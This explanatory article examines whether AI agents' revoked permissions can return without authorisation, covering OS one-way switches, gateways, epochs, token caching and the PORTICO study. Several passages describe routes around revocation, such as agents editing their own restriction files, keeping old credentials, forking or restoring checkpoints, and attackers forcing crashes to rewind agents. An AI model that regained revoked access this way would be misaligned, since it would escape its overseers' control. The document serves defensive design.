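# Whether revoked capabilities in AI agents can be restored without authorisation

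## What it means to revoke and to restore an agent's capability

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and a surrounding program carries them out on other systems, such as a mailbox, a database or a bank account. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for digital identity), distinguishes chatbots, which produce text, from agents, which act on decisions the model makes as it runs. Whoever gives an agent the means to act may later want to take them back, perhaps because the job is over or the agent has made serious mistakes. The withdrawal may not last, because a program that crashes may restart from a saved copy that predates it, or a colleague may switch a setting back on without knowing why it was off. The question is whether a capability, meaning anything an agent can do that someone may want to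 withdraw, can return without a fresh decision by a party entitled to restore it.

In an example adapted from *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), a study of agents that rewrite their own code, a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The administrator gives the agent permission to spend up to 100 units of money through an outside payment service, then revokes that permission at noon. Every payment request goes to the service, and money moves only if the service accepts the request. If the service accepts a new payment from the agent at 12:05, several different faults could be responsible.

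### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own only produces output. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering account of the company's hosted agent service, describes the system around the model. A program called the harness calls the model in a loop and passes its requests for action to the systems that carry them out. The session is a log of everything that has happened so far, and the sandbox is a closed-off environment where the model can run code and edit files. For custom tools, the service keeps credentials (the tokens that prove a right to use an outside service) in a vault outside the sandbox. A separate proxy fetches the credentials and calls the outside service, so the harness never handles them.

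The administrator of the payments agent could record the noon revocation in any of several places, with different results.

| Part | What it holds | How to record the revocation there | What that leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Knowledge of how to prepare a payment | Retrain the model | Copies of the old weights |
| Harness | A "pay" tool that the model can call | Remove the tool | Other programs that hold the same credential |
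| Stored state | The log, the agent's notes, past approvals | Add an entry, or delete the approval | Saved copies from before noon |
| Credentials | A token for the payment service | Delete the token, or have its issuer cancel it | After mere deletion, any other copy of the token |
| Payment service | Its record of who may pay, and how much | Remove the agent from the record | Payments it has already accepted |

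Revoking an agent's capability can take more than removing a tool from its harness. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes the list of available tools, which determines what an agent can call, from authorisation, which determines what it is allowed to do. Removing the "pay" tool stops the agent from calling it but leaves its authorisation to pay in place. Agents in commercial use also often save a user's past approvals as rules and match later actions against them, as *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) found by reading their source code. If an administrator cancels the permission at the payment service but forgets the saved rule, the two records will disagree.

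When records of a permission disagree, the payment service's record determines whether money can move. *ResidualAuth* (2026), a test of whether language agents keep track of revoked permissions, scores the agent's proposal separately from the effect that a gateway lets through. If an agent wrongly proposes an action and the gateway blocks it, the agent has made a mistake but has not regained the permission.

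### Permission and ability

All of this works because spending money requires someone else's cooperation. A permission, such as the right to spend 100 units, is a right to act on a resource, and the resource or a gate in front of it can refuse the action. An ability is a skill or piece of knowledge held in the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. Suppose the model behind the payments agent can write a convincing fake invoice. It needs no other service to produce that text, so the ability works wherever the weights run, and the administrator's noon entry at the payment service does not affect it. Withdrawing the ability requires changing the model or putting a filter around it, and the filter has no effect if someone runs the weights without it.

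The two kinds of capability, permissions and abilities, affect each other. A common precaution is to give an agent a token with narrow rights, but Anthropic points out that this assumes the model cannot do certain things with a limited token, and that models keep getting more capable. Next year's model may be able to do more with the same permission, even if it looked harmless when granted. Anthropic responded by putting the tokens out of reach of the sandbox where the model's code runs, which restricts the model's permissions without changing its abilities.

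### Revocation, and what counts as restoration

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial whose vocabulary the field still uses, defines revoking as taking away "previously authorized access from some principal", where a principal is any person or program to which a system grants rights. For agents, the definition must also cover enforcement, so revocation is an authorised decision to withdraw a capability, together with the enforcement of that decision. If an administrator only announces that an agent may no longer make payments, the payment service will still accept the agent's requests. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which covers agents acting inside a user's own accounts, says that enforcement should invalidate active credentials and stop pending automated work while leaving the user's account running, so that a company can still pay its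 suppliers by hand.

South distinguishes revocation from de-provisioning, which permanently removes an agent's identity and all its entitlements. Even after its access is properly revoked, a compromised agent that has not been de-provisioned may lie dormant, keeping its registration and its trust relationships with other systems. Restoring the permission may then require changing only one entry.

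Unauthorised restoration is the return of a revoked capability, by any method and for any motive, without a new decision by a party entitled to grant it. A permission has been restored only if the resource would accept the agent's requests again, so a request that a payment service rejects does not count.

In the first case, the revocation never took full effect. Suppose an agent queues a payment at 11:58, its permission is revoked at noon, and a remote program makes the payment at 12:03. The permission was not restored, because the revocation never stopped the queued payment. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller who receives a successful reply to a cancellation request, revokes the agent's token and sees that the local process has exited. All three observations are true, but work already in a queue can still go through. The reply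 shows only that some endpoint accepted or attempted the cancellation, and the exit shows only that one process ended. Revoking the token means that its issuer will no longer honour that particular token, but other credentials derived from it may remain valid.

An incomplete revocation and a restoration look the same on the company's bank statement, since both appear as a payment after noon. Fixing an incomplete revocation means finding and closing the paths that are still open, while fixing a restoration requires a way to stop closed paths from reopening. A workable test is whether all paths from the agent to the payment service were shut at the same time at any point after noon. If they were, and one later opened without a new grant, the permission was restored.

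An authorised new grant can also look like the restoration of a revoked capability. An administrator may legitimately decide to let an agent make payments again, and the grant counts as new because of its source. In Zhu and Wang's scheme for self-modifying agents, an agent can continue after the authority it depended on is revoked only if it receives a grant from a source that does not derive from the revoked one. Running the same code as before is not enough, because two programs can be byte-for-byte identical while only one has permission to act.

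*Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (2026) proposes a comparable rule for a monitor that watches web applications. The monitor treats a revoked right as restored only after a reauthorisation event whose origin is independent of the evidence behind the revocation. Successful operations after the revocation do not count, because they may be symptoms of the fault the monitor is meant to detect. Restoring one action also leaves other actions on the same object revoked. These rules belong to one proposed detector and are not a general standard, but they carry over well to AI agents. If a payment goes through after an agent's right to pay has been revoked, that is not evidence that the right has been restored. Restoring the agent's right to read the account balance does not restore its right to spend the money either.

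*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that revocation at common law ends an agent's actual authority but does not by itself end its ostensible authority, the authority outsiders may reasonably take it to have. A supplier who accepts an order from the payments agent at five past twelve, in good faith and without notice of the revocation, may be able to hold the company to the bargain. The company may then owe the money even though the agent's permission to pay has not returned and the payment service can still refuse its requests.

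### Tokens, lists and complete mediation

How firmly a revocation holds depends heavily on how the system represents the permission. Saltzer and Schroeder describe two basic methods. One gives the user a capability token, an unforgeable reference to a resource that lets whoever presents it use that resource. (Security engineers call this token a "capability", a narrower use of the word than the one above.) The other keeps an access list of permitted users at the resource and checks each requester's identity against it.

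*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that an agent's token specify the resource, the permitted operation, limits on values, an expiry time, whether the holder may delegate it, and what approval it requires. For example, a payments agent's token might allow it to submit payments to one service, up to 100 units in total, until Friday, with no right to delegate.

Tokens are quick to check but hard to revoke. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, Doe gives Smith a token for a file and then realises that the file contains confidential material. Doe can't disable Smith's copy of the token because Doe doesn't know where it is stored. The only recourse is to destroy the file, which also harms everyone else who was using it properly. With an access list, Doe removes Smith's name and Smith's next attempt to access the file fails. Saltzer and Schroeder also report a solution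 for tokens, due to Redell, in which the token points to an intermediate object that points to the file. Whoever controls the intermediate object can destroy it, which disables every copy of the token that depends on it. If Doe creates a separate intermediate object for each recipient, Doe can cut off Smith without affecting the others.

Access lists also have a weakness. Checking the list on every operation is slow, so a system may check once and remember the answer, and a later change to the list does not update that answer. This is one reason for the principle that Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation: the system must check authority for every access to every object. They state two corollaries that are important for restoration: the principle covers recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and the system must update any remembered answers whenever authority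 changes.

Complete mediation is harder to achieve for agents than for the file systems of 1975. Zhou and Zhang observe that one action by an agent may set off effects across tools, other agents and external services, so a check on the first call may not cover what follows. South notes that some agents operate a web browser as a person would, which bypasses the checks that services place on their programming interfaces. If the payments agent can log in to the payment service's website as the company's treasurer, an entry that bars the agent by name will not stop it.

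### Routes back, and who might take them

The simplest way to restore a revoked capability is for a person or program to put the agent back on the access list. Saltzer and Schroeder show why this is hard to rule out. To learn whether a user can reach a file, one must check whether the user is on its list, whether the user can change the list, whether the user can change who may change it, and so on. Some operating systems end this chain of permissions with restrictions that a program cannot lift once it has accepted them.

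A revoked capability can also keep working if the payment service, or a gateway in front of it, relies on an authorisation check made before the revocation. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) tested this with 112 scripted operations whose authority was out of date or could no longer be confirmed. A system that relied on earlier approvals rejected none of them, while one that checked again at each sensitive step rejected all 112. The tests ran locally, so they do not measure how quickly a revocation spreads through a large network of real services. Keeping the agent well informed is not enough, because, as *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) notes, the revocation can arrive after the agent last checks.

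The permission may also survive as a delegated right if the agent passed part of it to a helper before noon. South calls revocation along such chains "largely unsolved". A checkpoint, a saved state of the agent, may contain an approval that was valid when the system saved it. In *Agent libOS* (2026), an experimental operating layer for agents, a checkpoint includes records of authority along with messages and tool settings. A copy of the agent may also have its own grant. In Zhu and Wang's example, a rule gives each of two copies the original's allowance of 100 units, for a total of 200. Abilities can also return when later training restores what earlier training suppressed.

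Strictly, a stale check or a delegated right is often incomplete revocation, because the old answer or the helper's token never stopped working. It becomes restoration when something reintroduces the old permission, such as when a gateway restarts after the noon revocation and loads its morning records. The two are hard to separate in practice, and a design that guards against only one will not protect the company's money.

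Either the agent itself or a human attacker might take these routes. Zhu and Wang assume an agent that keeps old credentials, forks repeatedly and restores earlier versions of itself. They assume this so that their safeguards do not depend on the agent's good behaviour, and it is not evidence that deployed agents behave this way. *ACRFence* (2026) considers human attackers instead. An outsider who controls a service the agent uses can cause a crash at a chosen moment, after which the agent's framework automatically restores an earlier state. An insider, such as an employee with access to a rewind feature, can return the agent to the point just after a manager gave a single-use approval, and so reuse the approval.

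A revoked permission may also return without anyone trying to restore it. When a harness crashes in Anthropic's service, a new one starts, fetches the session log and resumes from the last event, as customers want. Whether the permission returns depends on where the administrator recorded the revocation. A cancellation recorded at the payment service would survive the restart because the recovery doesn't rebuild that service, but one held only in the crashed harness's memory would be lost.

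## One-way switches

Saltzer and Schroeder's chain of questions about who may change an access list can be long, and a revocation is only as secure as the weakest answer. A one-way switch ends the chain early. It is an operation that removes a permission and that the restricted party cannot reverse.

Let P(t) be the set of permissions that a party holds after its t-th operation. The switch is one-way if, for every operation the party can carry out from then on,

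P(t+1) ⊆ P(t).

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the left-hand set also belongs to the right-hand set, so P may stay the same or lose members, but it may not gain any. Because this holds for every operation, an agent that lacks the right to make payments at noon cannot regain it by itself later. An agent that swaps its only permission, to read the account balance, for the right to make payments violates the condition, even though it still has exactly one permission.

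The formula must also specify a party and a period. The party may be one program, a program and everything it starts, or a whole machine, and the period may end when the program exits or when the machine restarts. P also has to include whatever the party can obtain by using what it already has. An agent allowed to open any file in a folder gains no new permission by opening one. Similarly, if an agent can edit the access list, removing its name from the list removes nothing from P, because the agent can add the name back.

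### Switches kept by the operating system

A running program, called a process, must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to do almost anything outside its own memory, such as opening a file or a network connection. These requests are known as system calls. The kernel keeps a record of what each process may request, and stores it in memory that ordinary processes can't write to. The kernel can therefore provide a system call that adds restrictions to the record without providing one that removes them.

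The system call documented in OpenBSD's *pledge(2)* is a one-way switch. OpenBSD, a Unix-like operating system, divides its standard functions into about three dozen subsystems, and a program uses the call to list the ones it will still need. The kernel blocks the rest, usually by killing the process when it tries to use one. Later calls can shorten the list but not lengthen it. OpenBSD's *pledge*, another version of the manual page, is worded more strongly: "abilities can never be regained", where "abilities" means permissions, not a model's skills. In an optional mode, the kernel ignores a request to lengthen the list but still reports success, so a program's log might show that a permission was restored when it was not.

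Linux splits the job between two mechanisms. The first, seccomp, attaches a filter to a process, and the kernel runs the filter on every system call to decide whether to allow it. A process can add filters if the existing ones permit this, but none of the four operations listed in Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)* removes one. When filters return different results, the kernel applies the most severe. Suppose each filter only allows or refuses calls, and let A₁ to Aₙ be the sets of calls that the filters allow. The process can then make only the calls that every filter allows, A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ. Adding a filter can't enlarge this set, so the shrinking-set condition holds for system calls.

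The second mechanism concerns Unix programs marked setuid, which run with their owner's rights no matter who starts them. An ordinary user can therefore start a program that runs as the superuser, the account that may administer the whole machine. The Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* describes a bit, no_new_privs, that any process can set and no process can unset. Once it is set, starting a program does not give the process any privilege it lacked before. The bit does not remove existing privileges, and it blocks only this way of gaining new ones. A process with suitable privileges can still change its user identity by a direct call, and it can still receive open files from other processes.

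A process without administrative rights must set no_new_privs before it attaches a filter. Otherwise, an attacker could use a filter to gain permissions. The filter could falsely report success when a superuser program tried to give up its rights, and the program would keep running with them. However, setting no_new_privs may stop some Linux security modules from imposing tighter limits when a new program starts, according to the Linux kernel documentation.

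FreeBSD, a relative of OpenBSD, instead uses Capsicum, a framework developed at the University of Cambridge with contributors from Google. Capsicum treats file descriptors, the handles that the kernel gives a process for open files and connections, as capability tokens. According to FreeBSD's *capsicum(4)*, a process that enters capability mode gives up access to system-wide namespaces, so it can no longer open a file by its full path. It can access only about 60 of more than 15,000 system parameters. The process keeps its existing handles and can narrow them, for example to permit reading and writing a file but not changing who may access it.

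A process keeps some of its access after entering capability mode, and this can matter more than the access it loses. FreeBSD's *cap_enter(2)*, the manual page for the call that enters this mode, lists other inherited rights that developers should watch for, including access to the contents of memory. If the payments agent's process has already loaded its token and opened a connection to the payment service, it can still make payments in capability mode. To prevent this, whoever sets up the restriction must close the connection or limit what its handle allows before the process enters that mode.

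The oldest style of switch covers an entire machine. BSD systems, such as OpenBSD and FreeBSD, have a number called the securelevel, which the superuser may raise at any time. According to OpenBSD's *securelevel*, at level 1 even the superuser can't write directly to a disk that holds a mounted file system, or remove the "immutable" flag that protects a file from changes. Level 2 also stops anyone from changing the firewall's rules or setting the clock back. OpenBSD describes level 2 as a last line of defence in case an attacker takes over the superuser account.

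The BSD systems differ on who may lower the level. On OpenBSD only init may do so, and NetBSD's *secmodel_securelevel(9)* gives the same rule, identifying init as process number 1. Under FreeBSD's rule, as reproduced in CheriBSD's *security*, no process can lower it. So on OpenBSD and NetBSD the switch is one-way for everyone except init. A debugger built into OpenBSD's kernel can also change the level. Turning off two debugger settings prevents this, and nobody can turn them on again through the normal interface while the level is 1 or higher.

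Except for securelevel, these are all calls that a process makes to restrict itself, so an administrator can't make them for a payments agent that is already running. If the limits are known in advance, a trusted program can apply them to itself at launch and then start the agent's code under them. To add limits later, the administrator needs a harness written to make the call when told to, or must stop the process and start a more restricted one.

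### What child processes inherit

An AI agent that writes software often starts other programs, such as compilers and tests, so a restriction that covered only the first process would be of little use. Unix starts a program in two steps: the fork call copies the running process, and the execve call replaces the program inside a process with a different one. Copying a whole agent, with its memory and credentials, involves more than copying a process. The switches compare as follows.

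| Switch | Who is restricted | Copy made by fork | Program started by execve | What ends the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pledge | The process | Not spelled out in the manual | Unrestricted by default | Exit, or starting a program for which no limits were set |
| no_new_privs | The process | Restricted | Restricted | Exit |
| seccomp filter | One thread, or all threads on request | Restricted | Restricted | Exit |
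| Capability mode | The process | Restricted, if made after the switch | Restricted | Exit |
| securelevel | The whole machine | Restricted | Restricted | Reboot, or init on OpenBSD and NetBSD |

By default, pledge does not meet the definition. A pledged process that has kept the right to start other programs can start one in the same process with no pledge active, so the restricted party can expand P through an operation it is allowed to perform. The guarantee that permissions never return therefore covers the program that made the pledge, but not necessarily the program that replaces it. OpenBSD expects the new program to make its own pledge, which is reasonable when cooperative developers wrote both programs, but much less so when an agent chooses which program to run or writes it.

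An OpenBSD process can close the gap in two ways. It can give up the right to start programs, or it can set a second list in advance, which the kernel applies to the next program the process runs. The kernel also refuses to start setuid programs when this second list is set.

The same problem arises on a smaller scale among threads, the strands of execution that run side by side within a Linux process. A filter binds the thread that attached it, but the others keep their old permissions unless the process asks the kernel to synchronise them. According to the Linux man-pages, if even one thread can't adopt the new filter, the kernel attaches it to none of them and reports a failure. A launcher that ignored the report would start the agent without the new restriction.

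### Reboots and fresh processes

A reboot ends every process and returns the securelevel to its starting value. O'Reilly's *System Security Profiles and Kernel Security (securelevel)*, from the handbook *FreeBSD Unleashed*, describes rebooting as the only way to lower the level on FreeBSD. The shrinking-set condition therefore holds at most until the next reboot.

The machine may not restore the restrictions when it restarts, because the start-up programs run before the securelevel rises, and anyone who can alter them controls what happens in the interval. NetBSD's protection therefore holds only if, while the level is above 0, nobody can modify any program that runs at level 0 or lower, or any data or configuration file that such a program uses. This includes shell scripts and the kernel. If an agent can write to one of these files, it has an operation that enlarges P after the next reboot.

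CheriBSD recommends setting the immutable flag on everything that runs before the level is set, but says this rule makes upgrades much more difficult and might be excessive. It also warns that locking too many files can hide an intrusion, because unexpected changes to files are one of the best signs of a break-in. Hardware fuses and counters keep their state through a reboot, so they depend less on locked files.

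A new process can restore a revoked capability without a reboot, which makes it a more ordinary problem. Restrictions pass from parent to child, so a process started by an unrestricted parent begins unrestricted, even if its siblings are restricted. Suppose that at noon the administrator orders the harness to run the payments agent's code in a sandbox without internet access. The sandbox crashes at one o'clock, and the harness starts another from the configuration it loaded that morning, which still allows internet access. The kernel worked as documented and the old process never regained access, but the agent is back online without anyone having decided to reconnect it. A helper process started before noon would never have been restricted, since even Capsicum binds only the descendants that a process creates after it enters capability mode.

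### Help from other programs

A restricted process can also request actions from a less restricted one. FreeBSD's libcasper library provides services that can open files or establish network connections for sandboxed programs. On Linux, a seccomp filter can forward a system call to a supervising program, which determines the response. These features are deliberate, because many useful programs could not run inside a sandbox without help.

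The no_new_privs flag prevents a process from gaining privileges by starting a setuid program, but it has no effect on a privileged service that is already running and accepts requests. If such a service makes payments whenever the agent asks, the agent can still pay, even if its own process has lost its internet connection. The revocation is not complete until the service refuses the agent's requests.

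The definition is harder to apply when a permission comes from outside the process. Another process can pass an open file or connection to a process in capability mode, which may then use it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* describes how a supervisor can place one directly into the process it supervises. P grows in both cases, but the definition still holds because the restricted process can't make P grow alone. However, the guarantee now depends on how everyone else who holds the permission behaves.

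Whether passing an agent an open connection counts as an unauthorised restoration depends on who passed it and why. If an administrator decides that the agent may make payments again and a management program passes it a connection, the agent has received a new grant. If a helper passes on a connection left over from before the revocation, the permission has returned without a new grant. The kernel cannot distinguish the two transfers. On OpenBSD, a program can block such transfers in advance by using pledge to give up the ability to receive open files from other processes. This is safer for an agent that does not need to receive them.

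P can also grow without help from another program. If a seccomp filter lists the calls it forbids and allows all others, it will allow any call added in a later version of Linux until someone updates the list. The Linux man-pages strongly recommend listing the permitted calls instead, which leaves new ones forbidden.

### Settings the agent can edit

Many limits on an agent are not enforced by a kernel. A harness might turn off internet access because of a line in a configuration file, or an administrator might add a sentence to the prompt telling the agent not to make payments. In daily use, these limits may be hard to tell apart from a one-way switch because the agent mostly stays within them.

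An agent that can write to the file holding its own restrictions can restore a permission that was removed, either immediately or when the harness next reads the file. It might do this without intending to evade the restriction. For example, an agent asked to fix a failing installation might change the setting because it was blocking the installation. The same applies to saved approvals of the kind described in *When Consent Outlives Context*, if the agent can write to where its harness stores them. A rule that no agent may grant itself permissions has to cover these files to have any effect.

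An instruction in the prompt is weaker still, because it affects what the model is likely to propose without removing any permission. The harness may also drop the instruction when it shortens a long conversation or starts a new one.

A configuration file can still be part of a sound design. Suppose a launcher reads the file, applies the seccomp filter it specifies, and only then starts the agent's code. Editing the file afterwards doesn't affect the running process, because the filter is already in the kernel. The edit does affect the next process, so the file has to be somewhere the agent can't write, such as outside its sandbox. NetBSD's rule about start-up files applies the same principle on a larger scale.

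### From one process to the whole agent

For a single running process, a switch kept by the kernel is a strong guarantee because the process can't regain what it gave up without outside help, whatever the model has read or whatever code it has written. Pledge meets this standard only if the process has also given up the right to start programs, or has set a second list that adds nothing to the first. The guarantee assumes that the kernel checks every relevant path. Linux didn't do this before version 4.8, so a program with debugging access to a filtered process could alter a system call after the filter had approved it. Later versions run the check again. The Linux kernel documentation, which still carries the older warning, also states that filtering system calls "isn't a sandbox" and that developers should combine it with other protections.

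A one-way switch applied to one process does not remove capabilities the agent has elsewhere. Cutting off one sandbox leaves the agent's payment token valid for any other program that has a copy. Copies of the agent made before the switch keep the capabilities they had, and the switch does not affect the abilities in the model's weights.

Let Pᵢ(t) be the permissions of the agent's i-th running process at time t. The agent has at least the union of these sets, P₁(t) ∪ P₂(t) ∪ …, and this union can grow even if each set meets the shrinking-set condition described in the manuals, because the harness can add a new process with permissions that all the others have lost. To extend the guarantee from the process to the agent, the launcher has to give each new process only permissions that are still in force. It therefore needs an up-to-date record of revocations that outlasts the processes and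 that the agent can't edit.

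## Authorisation checks at the moment of use

A launcher that reads the record of revocations only when it starts a process will miss a revocation that comes a minute later. An authorisation check avoids this by testing the permission each time the agent attempts an action. Whether the check catches a revocation then depends on where it takes place and how old its information is, not on when a process started or which of the agent's processes sent the request.

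### A gate in front of the resource

Suppose the payments agent holds the payment service's secret key. To revoke its permission, the administrator must delete every copy of the key or have the service replace it, which also cuts off every other program that uses it. A gateway between the agent and the service avoids this problem. It keeps the key, and the agent receives a reference that works only at the gateway. To pay a supplier, the agent sends the reference, the amount and the supplier's name. The gateway looks up the reference in its record and, if the entry is still active, makes the payment with the key.

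At noon the administrator marks the entry as revoked. Copies of the reference may remain in the agent's memory, in log files and in saved sessions, but the gateway now rejects them all, so nobody has to find them.

The idea goes back to David Redell's 1974 doctoral thesis on protection in operating systems, which introduced the intermediate object that Saltzer and Schroeder described a year later. The gateway does the same job over a network, using a database entry instead of an object in memory.

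Complete mediation requires the gateway to be the only route to the payment service. A copy of the real key in a forgotten configuration file would let the agent bypass the gateway and make payments. The gateway should also run outside the agent's framework (the code that runs its loop), because a stop control inside the framework works only if every action passes through that code and nothing has altered it.

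A careless later grant can undo an earlier revocation. Suppose the company decides on Friday to let the agent pay suppliers again, and the administrator switches the old entry back to live. Every copy of the old reference then works again, including any that a helper program or a thief has kept, even though the company meant to restore only the agent's permission.

An epoch prevents this. The gateway's record holds a current number E for the agent, and each grant carries the number e that was current when the administrator issued it. The gateway accepts a request only if

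e = E.

Revocation raises E by one. If the morning's grant carries the number 7, the noon revocation raises E to 8, and Friday's new grant carries 8. The new grant works and the morning's grant still doesn't. This protection fails if E goes back down, which could happen if someone restored the gateway's database from an old backup.

### Signed tokens and current records

Looking up every request in a central record takes time, so many services rely on signed tokens instead. The issuer writes a short statement, for example that the agent may submit payments until 1 p.m., and signs it with a private key. The payment service can then use the matching public key to confirm, without contacting the issuer, that the issuer signed the statement and that nobody has altered it since.

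After the noon revocation, the token's signature is still valid and the token has not expired, so a service that checks only these two things will keep accepting payments until 1 p.m. Disabling the agent's account with the issuer prevents the agent from getting another token but does not invalidate the one it already has. For up to an hour, the administrator's screen can show the agent as disabled while the payment service still accepts its payment requests.

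To detect the revocation, the service must also compare the token with a current record. It can keep its own list of tokens, or it can send the token to the issuer and wait for an answer. OAuth 2.0, a common standard for this kind of access, has an extension for these queries called token introspection. Many services cache the answer, meaning they save it and reuse it for a while. The table assumes that the record changes at exactly noon and that the token expires at 1 p.m.

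| What the payment service checks | Latest time a payment can get through | How often it must reach the record |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry time | 1 p.m. | Never |
| Also the record, with each answer cached for five minutes | 12:05 p.m. | Every five minutes of use |
| Also the record, for every request | Noon | Every request |

Shortening the life of the token is a common compromise. If tokens last five minutes, the agent must keep returning to the issuer for new ones, and the issuer can check the record each time. If the agent's access is revoked at noon, its last token expires by 12:05. But the agent needs a longer-lived credential to identify itself when it renews, and the issuer must check that credential against the record too, or a revoked agent could renew its tokens indefinitely.

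Expiry also ends permissions that nobody wanted to withdraw. A long job may fail halfway because its token expired. The easy fix is to issue tokens that last longer, but a revoked agent can then keep working for longer. Expiry also relies on the clock of the machine that checks the token. If the agent could set that clock back, an expired token would become valid again.

### How much an agent can do after revocation

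A limited number of requests can still succeed during the delay, and the limit is easy to calculate. Suppose the administrator decides at time 0 to revoke the permission, and the record changes d seconds later. The gateway caches each answer for c seconds, and the agent sends at most r requests per second.

In the worst case, the gateway consults the record an instant before it changes and learns that the permission is valid. It can use this answer until time d + c, when it must consult the record again and learns of the revocation. Requests can therefore succeed for at most d + c seconds, and their number N satisfies

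N ≤ r × (d + c),

give or take one request for rounding. If the payments agent makes one payment every ten seconds, the administrator needs a minute to change the record, and the gateway caches answers for five minutes, then up to 0.1 × (60 + 300) = 36 payments can go through after the decision.

The same formula covers a service that checks only signatures, because a signed token works like a cached answer that the agent carries. The issuer may sign a token just before the record changes, so the token's full lifetime replaces c. With one-hour tokens and the other numbers unchanged, the agent could make 366 payments.

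The formula doesn't limit the size of a payment, so the company also needs a cap on the total. At 5 units each, 36 payments would come to 180 units, but a gateway that keeps a running total would stop the agent at its original allowance of 100. The cap works however slowly the revocation takes effect, provided the gateway keeps the total rather than the agent.

The bound fails for caches that restart the c seconds every time they use an answer, because an agent that sends requests often enough can keep an old approval in the cache forever. If caches are in series, their expiry times add up, because one may copy an answer from another just before it expires there. The value of r must include requests from everyone who can use the permission, so if ten copies of an agent share one reference, the company must count the requests from all ten.

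Setting the cache lifetime c to zero makes gateways consult the record for every request, which slows the agent down and makes the record a bottleneck. Alternatively, the record can notify every gateway as soon as a permission changes. A gateway that misses the message would keep using the old answer, so cached answers still need an expiry time.

Even a check on every request leaves a small gap. If the revocation arrives after the gateway has approved a payment but before the money moves, the payment still goes through. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a study of temporary permissions for agents that write software, offers two remedies. The system can process revocations and actions strictly one after another, or it can check the permission again immediately before the action takes effect.

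### When the record is unavailable

A gateway that can't reach its record must accept or refuse requests without current information. Accepting them ("failing open") keeps the company's suppliers paid during an outage, but it also lets anyone who can break the connection restore every revoked permission at once. This would be a restoration in the strict sense, since the gateway had already been refusing the agent.

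Refusing payments when permissions can't be checked ("failing closed") keeps revoked permissions revoked, but a fault in one database then stops all the company's automated payments. That makes the database an obvious target for an attacker who wants to disrupt the business. For payments, this risk is usually better than letting unchecked requests through, since staff can pay urgent bills by hand. It would be harder to accept for an agent that controls something that can't safely stop.

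The contents of the record also affect what happens when it fails. If the record is empty after a fault, every old permission appears valid if it was a list of revoked permissions, but none does if it was a list of live ones. Similarly, a seccomp filter that lists permitted system calls is safer than one that lists forbidden calls.

Caching complicates both policies. A gateway that fails closed may still use answers it saved before the outage, which does no further harm as long as those answers expire on schedule. But some caches can keep using expired answers for as long as the source is down. That setting is sensible for a news website, but on a payment gateway it would make c as long as the outage.

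### PORTICO's temporary handles

Santos-Grueiro built and tested a gate of this kind, PORTICO, for coding agents. Such agents often receive broad access for a whole task even though they need some files only briefly. PORTICO sits between the model and its tools. For each task, it reads a contract that lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, what ends each temporary grant, and what it may never do.

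In the main example, an agent has to carry a timeout setting from one source file into another. It starts with access to the first file, a test for that file, and the command that runs the test. The contract also lets it request the second file. When it does, PORTICO creates handles for reading and writing that file, which the agent can use from its next step. If the agent tries to read packaging notes, PORTICO refuses because the contract doesn't allow it. Once the tests pass, PORTICO closes the grant and removes the handles from the list of tools shown to the model. If the agent sends an old handle anyway, PORTICO rejects it before anything happens to the file.

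The handles are references with no force of their own, like the payments agent's reference at the gateway. PORTICO ties each one to a task, an epoch, a resource, a type of access and an effect, and keeps this information on its own side. Santos-Grueiro states the test for whether the agent may use a capability as a logical formula, which in simplified notation reads

allowed = G ∧ F ∧ (I ∨ L).

Here ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". G means that no general prohibition applies, F that the action suits the current phase of the task, I that the agent had the permission from the start, and L that a live grant covers it. Closing a grant makes L false, and if I is also false, the whole expression is false.

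PORTICO does not let the agent decide when a grant ends or begins again. A test result counts only if PORTICO itself launched the test, and the model's statement that it has finished the job has no effect. Reopening a closed grant requires a new event from a trusted source, such as a person's approval or a new subgoal from the coordinating program. That program could issue a subgoal without anyone reviewing it, so the quality of the decision depends on whoever wrote the contract.

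Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that never revokes, to isolate the effect of revocation. Both gave the agent the same starting permissions and the same grants at the same steps. The main experiments used Qwen3-Coder 30B, a language model for programming, and some tests replaced the model with a fixed script. The table shows how often each system allowed the agent to use a permission again after its grant should have ended.

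| Attempted reuse | PORTICO | Same grants, no revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file again | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Writing to a file, fixed script | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| File, version-control and network actions, scripted agent | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| The same kinds of action, live model | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

These results follow almost directly from the design, since a system that never revokes permissions will accept an old handle. Santos-Grueiro describes the scripted file-write test as a check that the software follows its own rules. The ordinary scores are more informative. In the rereading test, both systems completed the task and the agent stayed within the permitted scope in all ten runs. A developer who looked only at those scores would have no reason to suspect that one system had left old permissions in place.

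A third system showed the model a broad menu of possible actions but applied PORTICO's check whenever the model tried to use one. It also blocked all six reuses of old permissions in the live-model test, so the check at the moment of use was enough to stop them even though the menu did not shrink. Hiding unavailable actions had a less consistent effect on what the model attempted. In one set of 20 runs, PORTICO blocked 67 forbidden proposals and the broad-menu system blocked 84. In a smaller set, PORTICO blocked 48 and the broad-menu system blocked 39.

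Revocation also reduced the number of tasks completed. In one supplementary set of tests on real software projects, the agent finished 31 of 42 tasks under PORTICO and all 42 without revocation. Santos-Grueiro attributes the difference to contracts that ended grants too early or provided no trusted way to renew them, and to models that did not request a new grant. A company that sees a quarter of its tasks fail will be tempted to make its grants last longer, which reduces the benefit of revocation.

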